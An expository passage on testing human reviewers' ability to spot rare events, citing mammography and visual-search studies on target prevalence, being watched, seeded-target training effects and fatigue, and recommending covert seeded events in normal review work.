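Evans and colleagues planted 100 mammogram cases in radiologists' normal work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in about three hours, knowing that it was a test and with cancer in half the cases, they missed only 12%. An open test like this could lead a team to expect a hit rate of 88% when the real one is 70%.

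Rare targets probably explain much of that difference. Knowing about the test may have helped too, but other experiments suggest a smaller effect. Miyazaki (2013), in *Increasing Visual Search Accuracy by Being Watched*, found that people searched pictures more slowly and missed fewer targets when they believed someone was watching them. A larger experiment, Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, measured both effects:

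| Pictures containing a target | Missed while being filmed | Missed while not being filmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.3% |

Being filmed reduced misses by less than 3 percentage points, while making targets common reduced them by about 25. A test that could affect someone's job might change behaviour more than a camera in a laboratory did.

Frequent seeded events can also improve the performance they are supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the pictures. Adding 50 pictures with planted Ts helped people find more of the Ts in the original 250. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were of one letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A test full of planted warnings may therefore make reviewers look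 good at finding warnings without measuring their ability to notice a changed setting.

A short test won't show the effects of fatigue. If reviewers normally watch for four hours a day, the test should last that long, with seeded events throughout. Comparing the hit rates in the first and last hours will show whether detection declines.

The best check on the chosen speed is to keep planting a few events in normal work. Reviewers can know about the planted events but not when they will appear. At two events per reviewer per week, eight reviewers would produce 200 results in about three months.
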